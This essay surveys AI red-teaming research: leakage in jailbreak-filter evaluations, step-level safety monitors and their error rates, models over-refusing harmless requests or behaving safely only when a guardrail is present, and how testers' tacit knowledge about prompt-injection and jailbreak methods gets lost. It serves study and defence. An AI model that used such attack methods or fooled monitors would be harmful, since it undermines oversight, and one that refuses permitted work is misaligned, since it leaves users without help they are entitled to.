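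Anthropic's dataset partly allows this because it identifies each attack's tester by an anonymous number. A researcher can put all of one person's attacks in either the training set or the test set, so that person's template doesn't appear in both. The same trick could still appear in both sets if two testers thought of it.

Peng and colleagues used different harmful requests for training and testing, so their filter could not succeed just by remembering the forbidden subjects. But all six types of jailbreak appeared in both sets. The 99.6 per cent reduction is therefore closer to the random split in the example, and the 93.6 per cent reduction lies somewhere between the two columns. They could have tested the filter on a new type of jailbreak by training it on five types and testing it on the sixth.

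*SkillAtlas* (2026) reuses records of attacks on agents' "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular job. A guard trained on these records predicted danger with 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 per cent for the best alternative. The researchers chose 240 of the 1,200 samples for testing by stratified sampling, which keeps the mix of categories similar in the training and test sets but does not by itself keep samples of the same skill together. The samples cover 200 skills, an average of six per skill, so unless the researchers also grouped them by skill, nearly every test sample would involve a skill that appeared in training, and the guard's accuracy on new skills could be lower.

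StepSafe avoids the most obvious leak, since Gu and colleagues used the red-teamed sequences only for training and tested the monitor on separate benchmarks.

### Refusing too much

A model trained to be safe can become too cautious, giving replies that are harmless but unhelpful. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (2025) calls this "exaggerated safety". Anthropic saw in 2022 that an assistant could become harmless by refusing to help, so it trained its preference model to reward helpfulness too.

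Measuring only resistance to attacks can hide how often a method makes a model refuse harmless requests. *ARES* compares its training data with data from three other red-teaming methods. The model trained on data from one of these, APRT, came second on both safety tests but wrongly refused 19 per cent of harmless requests, the highest rate of the four, compared with 9 per cent for ARES.

Gu and colleagues combine both kinds of error in one number, Youden's index:

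*J* = (share of unsafe sequences flagged) + (share of safe sequences left alone) − 1

A monitor that stops everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and one that stops nothing scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The table gives *J* multiplied by 100 for some of the monitors tested.

| Monitor | Unsafe sequences missed or caught too late | Safe sequences left alone | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% | 30.8 |
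| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% | 34.8 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% | 46.2 |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% | 66.6 |

ShieldAgent misses the fewest violations, but it interrupts about two thirds of the safe sequences. StepSafe balances these two kinds of error better than the other specialised monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model that the researchers simply instructed to act as a monitor, does better than StepSafe on both, but is presumably much more expensive to run at every step.

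*J* gives both errors equal weight, which may not suit everyday use. If ten of an agent's 10,000 tasks would end in a violation, the smaller StepSafe, at its benchmark rates, would catch about seven in time and interrupt around 2,000 harmless tasks. The safe sequences in these benchmarks probably look riskier than ordinary office work, so the real number of interruptions could be much lower. To find that number, a company would have to run the monitor on its own harmless tasks.

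The choice of harmless examples matters for the same reason. In the Rapid Response study, retraining the filter barely increased refusals of ordinary requests, but the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have adapted to that collection. A hospital or a chemistry teacher might see more wrongful refusals than the study found.

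### Learning the wrong lesson

Training can also teach a model to behave well only in the conditions it trained under. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares three ways of making reasoning models safer. Each model trained with a safety guardrail in its context, and the main test removed it. The methods' average training rewards ranged from 0.784 to 0.855, and the method with the highest reward brought no improvement on new prompts without the guardrail.

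That method had also trained on 1,000 prompts, while the other two had used 30. The result shows that neither a larger training set nor a better training score guarantees that the model has learned what the developer intended. It does not show that 30 prompts are better than 1,000, because the methods also differed.

For the inbox assistant, a team could look for this kind of failure by changing one thing at a time. It could keep the attack's wording but move it from an email to a calendar entry, or keep the trick but rewrite every sentence. It could also send a harmless email that quotes the attack, such as a warning from the IT department. If the filter blocks the warning but lets the rewritten attack through, it has probably learned to recognize the attack's wording rather than the weakness it exploits.

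### What developers disclose about their training

Readers of Anthropic's 2022 account can trace a finding from the tester's plan to the score used in training. This is harder to do with the public accounts from 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's account of Phi-3 and Anthropic's plans for the models after Mythos 5 show that findings were meant to influence training, but they don't show what any particular finding contributed.

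When a model's score on a known benchmark improves, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer fixed a general weakness or trained on attacks very similar to those in the test. The developer could help readers tell the difference without publishing any attacks, by stating how many original findings it used, how many families they formed and how many variants it made from each. It could also report results for families it kept out of training, along with the change in wrongful refusals.

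Publishing the attacks themselves is a harder decision. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that someone could use their dataset to train a more harmful model. They judged that the benefits of releasing it outweighed this risk, but regretted having to decide largely alone and asked for a neutral forum where developers could discuss such choices.

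## What testers know that written records leave out

Records of red-team attacks rarely explain how the tester came up with them. A developer can still train a filter on thousands of recorded attacks, but the missing explanation matters to someone who has to attack the next model, because the old prompts may no longer work. Part of that explanation may be tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person can use but has not put into words, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, who observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how.

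### Lasers built from written instructions

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) looked for such knowledge among physicists building a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and other laboratories were trying to copy it. The case suited Collins, a sociologist, because he could interview people in every laboratory involved and because a working laser was an indisputable sign of success.

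In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that everyone who tried to build the laser from written articles alone ended up with something that looked like a laser but produced no beam. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins the capacitor to the top electrode, but not that the wire has to be short. Builders who had visited a working laboratory made a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Those with only the diagram sensibly left the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire had too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work.

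Knowledge of this kind can spread slowly. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement on sapphire crystals that a Moscow team reported about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated it. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people pass on by working together. The table applies them to the inbox assistant, with invented examples.

| Kind of knowledge | Why a written account lacks it | Example from testing the assistant | Could a better record hold it? |
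|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | A contractor leaves out the attempts that failed | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and reader pay attention to different details | The tester doesn't think to mention that the inbox was nearly empty | Yes, if someone saves the whole set-up |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point at it | The tester can recognise a hesitant refusal but not define one | Partly, with annotated conversations |
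| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without noticing | The tester always starts a new conversation after a refusal | Partly, since a log would show the habit but not that it matters |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | The tester senses which wording sounds natural | Probably not |

Testing an AI system is only partly comparable to building a laser. An attack email is text, so a second tester can copy it exactly, which nobody can do with a laser. A thorough record can also include the set-up and the number of attempts, so tacit knowledge is a poor excuse for a finding that nobody else can reproduce. The comparison is stronger for finding the next attack. A physicist who had built one of the simpler lasers could build another in a few days, but a tester whose prompt stops working has to invent something new.

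### What testers say about their work

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and discussed it openly. The interviews took place in the first two months after ChatGPT's release. Participants ranged from security professionals to an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked each of them for more names. After the first interview, they began asking participants to share their screens and talk through an attack as they carried it out, hoping to uncover tacit knowledge.

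Participants described choosing the next move largely by feel. One said much of the skill was making snap judgements about which techniques would work. Another rejected the word "toolbox", because people know what a tool does, and compared the available techniques to a pile of unlabelled powders and potions. Inie and colleagues call this way of working "reflection-in-action", Donald Schön's term for forming and revising a plan while carrying it out.

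Testers also have to read the model's replies closely. One participant looked for problems in each result and worked backwards to fix them one by one. Another said that once the model introduces, say, werewolves into a story, they won't go away, and the only remedy is to undo the conversation to before they appeared. The deleted replies led the tester to change course, but nobody else will see them unless the software logs them.

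Testers may be able to write their skill down. Inie and colleagues turned their interviews into a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques, and one participant planned bias tests on a spreadsheet, with groups of people along one axis and approaches along the other. But a newcomer with a list of techniques still has to work out which one to try next, and the researchers found that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies.

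Later studies interviewed people who do red teaming as a job or as research. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China, mainly testers in companies, universities and government projects. More than half of the testers had less than a year's experience. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of attacks, including 15 PhD students. One participant read samples of the data to get "a feeling of how the model is actually behaving" before adjusting an algorithm. Another looked for patterns in the outputs by hand, then used them to write instructions for an automated judge, so at least some of this feeling for a model can be written down.

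Apart from the demonstrations, all three studies depend on what people said about their work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that watching testers could reveal more of their tacit knowledge. They chose interviews to learn people's reasons and because much of the work is confidential. But someone who works by intuition may come up with a tidy reason only when an interviewer asks for one.

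### Where the knowledge gets lost

The evidence that testers discard their failed attempts comes mainly from interviews. More than half of Inie and colleagues' participants had no organised way of keeping their prompts or the model's replies, and many thought they should have one. One kept notes and documents in "a jumbled mess", and the wider community shared most of its knowledge as screenshots. Professional teams may well be better organised now. The benchmark from Gray Swan's 2025 competition included only 4,700 of about 1.8 million attempts. The organisers logged the rest, but a team that receives only the benchmark can't see what the attackers tried and gave up on.

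Interviews also suggest that testers rarely record why they tried something. Some published reports leave out even the instructions testers received, which are much easier to write down than a hunch. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* examined 228 works on red-teaming. Some printed the instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others did not describe them. This evidence comes from documents rather than anyone's memory, but it concerns what organisers asked for, not what testers were thinking.

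Findings lose context when people fit them into a standard format. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked on single-message attacks. These fit a dataset with one prompt per row, but someone would have to shorten an attack that develops over ten exchanges. Interviewees who reused datasets also tended to keep the original harm categories, whatever product they had in mind. The interviewees reported these practices themselves, and the researchers reasonably infer that later users miss real risks as a result. Reporting forms also lose context because they have no field for it.

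None of these studies measured what a team loses when its testers leave, so that loss is also an inference, though Ren and colleagues' interviews make it plausible. One red team consisted entirely of four part-time interns, and some companies hired outside firms. At another company, men who found it distressing to review AI-generated pornography left the team or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the task to women. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay rather than an empirical study, that work becomes harder to trace when companies give it to a scattered temporary workforce. If they are right, a team may be unable to contact the one person who could explain an odd finding from a year earlier.

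Some testers are bound by secrecy agreements, as in OpenAI's GPT-5 biology bounty, but how much useful knowledge these keep from other testers can only be inferred. Gillespie and colleagues say that employees may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaching such agreements. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) suggests that the agreements may also stop people from discussing their experiences, but it draws on research into similar jobs and is mainly about testers' mental health. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry to be interviewed, and only three agreed. Companies may have discouraged the others from talking, or the others may have been too busy.

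Some knowledge never gets recorded because a manager stops the test. One tester told Ren and colleagues that his team had broken into the back end of a weather-prediction system. The company's leaders then ordered the team to stop attacking because they wanted the defenders to win.

### Keeping the whole conversation

The simplest remedy is to save everything. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a platform from Dreadnode, the start-up whose website testers used at DEF CON. A tester states a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them and reports the results. The platform saves each exchange, from the construction of the prompt to the analysis of the reply, so a reader who doubts a finding can trace it from the summary back to the prompt. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform,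 so their paper is good evidence of what the software stores but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

Like the log at DEF CON, this one includes failed attempts, but it contains much less about the tester's reasons. A reader can see that the tester changed the subject line after the sixth attempt, but not that a slightly different refusal gave the tester the idea, or which ideas the tester rejected without trying them.

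Testers steer Dreadnode's agent with requests such as "focus where we saw partial failures". Such a request records something the tester noticed and what they decided to do about it, so it is worth storing with the attacks that followed.

Someone also has to read long logs. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had helped run a competition with more than 2 million chats and thought hiring people to look at them all was infeasible. A short note marking the few points where the tester changed direction might be more useful than the whole log, and others could check the note against the log.

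### Writing down a guess that can fail

Logs record what a tester did, whereas Mao and colleagues' system saves explanations that later tests can refute. One explanation might be that an agent makes a privileged change for anyone who claims to own a file because it doesn't check where the claim came from. If a tester sees the agent make that check, the explanation is wrong.

The system has to state its hypothesis before it designs the attack, so it can't invent an explanation afterwards to suit the result. It also keeps hypotheses that turn out to be false and uses them to steer later searches away from the same ideas. An archive of successful attacks doesn't record false hypotheses, so each new tester may waste time on the same wrong idea.

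Across 18 combinations of test set, model and agent, Mao and colleagues' system produced 117 explanations. Attacks based on them succeeded in 47.0 per cent of new cases, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best of five other automated methods. This is the most direct measurement of whether saved explanations are useful, but the choice of model may explain part of the gap. All the methods used the same models to write the final attacks, but the other five searched with Qwen-3.7-Max, while Mao and colleagues' system searched with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Replaying the attacks published with each test set also worked better on average than any of the five other methods.

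A human tester could keep the same kind of record. Before the next attempt on the inbox assistant, they might write: "The summary mentioned the hidden instruction, so the assistant read it. If position matters, moving it will change the result." This takes a minute, but it interrupts people who work by trying things quickly. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study described getting caught up in trial and error for an hour or two after starting out of idle curiosity. A tester with only a hunch may also write down the first plausible reason that comes to mind. It would be better to accept "no idea, but the last reply seemed close" and look for the explanation in later tests.

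Mao and colleagues' results concern software that reads its own notes. To test whether such notes help people, researchers could give two groups of new testers the same past attacks, give the notes to only one group, and compare how many failures each group finds in a new model.

### Working side by side

When written accounts were not enough, the physicists visited each other. In 1998, researchers from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow. They did not reproduce the Russian result during either visit, and the crystal the Russian physicist left behind later turned out to be worse than he had said. In June 1999, after another week together and with a different crystal, the Glasgow team succeeded. One of its members then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

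The leader of the Glasgow team told Collins that the main thing they had learned was patience. They had been tempted to accept a figure once several runs agreed, but their visitor would keep making tiny changes for days. Collins adds that people persist longer when they are confident that a result is real. The same probably applies to AI testing, where someone who has watched a colleague succeed on the fortieth attempt is less likely to stop after ten.

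Testers already learn from each other. Coaching at DEF CON taught participants things that the written rules had not. Participants in Inie and colleagues' study developed each other's ideas in group chats, and one compared this to improvised theatre. In a review of Collins's 2010 book on tacit knowledge, Taber explains that Collins places a significant part of this knowledge in communities, not individuals. A record that credits one tester with one prompt may therefore miss much of what the group contributed.

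Majumdar and colleagues want a dedicated team of defenders to work with the attackers, an arrangement that security professionals call purple teaming. A defender who watches an attack unfold can ask why the tester took each step. But working closely together has drawbacks. One of Ren and colleagues' participants thought that testers who know how a model was trained become less creative, because they look where the training leads them to expect flaws. Another participant's boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win.

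Apprenticeship is also slow, and it keeps the skill within teams that have the resources for it. Collins suggests that even a small addition to written reports could help others repeat an experiment. A report of an AI finding could usefully include how many hours and attempts it took, so that the next tester would know how long to persist.

### Does automated search make this skill unnecessary?

If software can find attacks on its own, what human testers leave out matters much less. Research has moved in that direction, and 190 of the 228 works examined in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* describe automated methods. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85 per cent against Meta's Llama Scout without anyone writing code, and say their agent reduces weeks of work to hours. Mao and colleagues' system needed no more than 100 attempts in any setting to build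 its collection of explanations. Automated attackers can also log everything they do, so the record doesn't depend on whether a contractor stays. The log may not explain why the model proposed one attack rather than another, but the next team can run the same model again, whereas a tester who has left is no longer available.

Practitioners have been more sceptical. Of the 15 testers in Ren and colleagues' study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, and some called the tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews took place no later than 2025, and the tools have improved quickly since, so the testers' views are weak evidence of what the tools can do now.

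A better argument for human skill is that the new systems build on what people have already found. Dreadnode's agent chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, some of them taken from Microsoft's PyRIT. For attacks hidden in outside content, Mao and colleagues gave every method examples from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. One of Ren and colleagues' participants calls this the "cold start" problem, because experts have to supply the first examples in a new field before software can take over. However, the software used written examples, so this shows the value of good records of human findings without showing that every test needs a skilled human.

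Mao and colleagues compare their system only with other software and with published attacks. A fairer test of the claim that skilled testers are unnecessary would give the system and skilled testers the same targets and the same number of attempts, then count both the successful attacks and the different weaknesses each found.

People may be needed to judge results for longer than they are needed to find them. Most of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed trusted human judgement more than automated judges, and one had seen an automated judge give the same prompt different scores. But human testers lack some of the knowledge they need. A researcher working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. None of the 22 had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red-teaming, so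 even a perfect log of their work would lack what a chemist or a lawyer could have told them.
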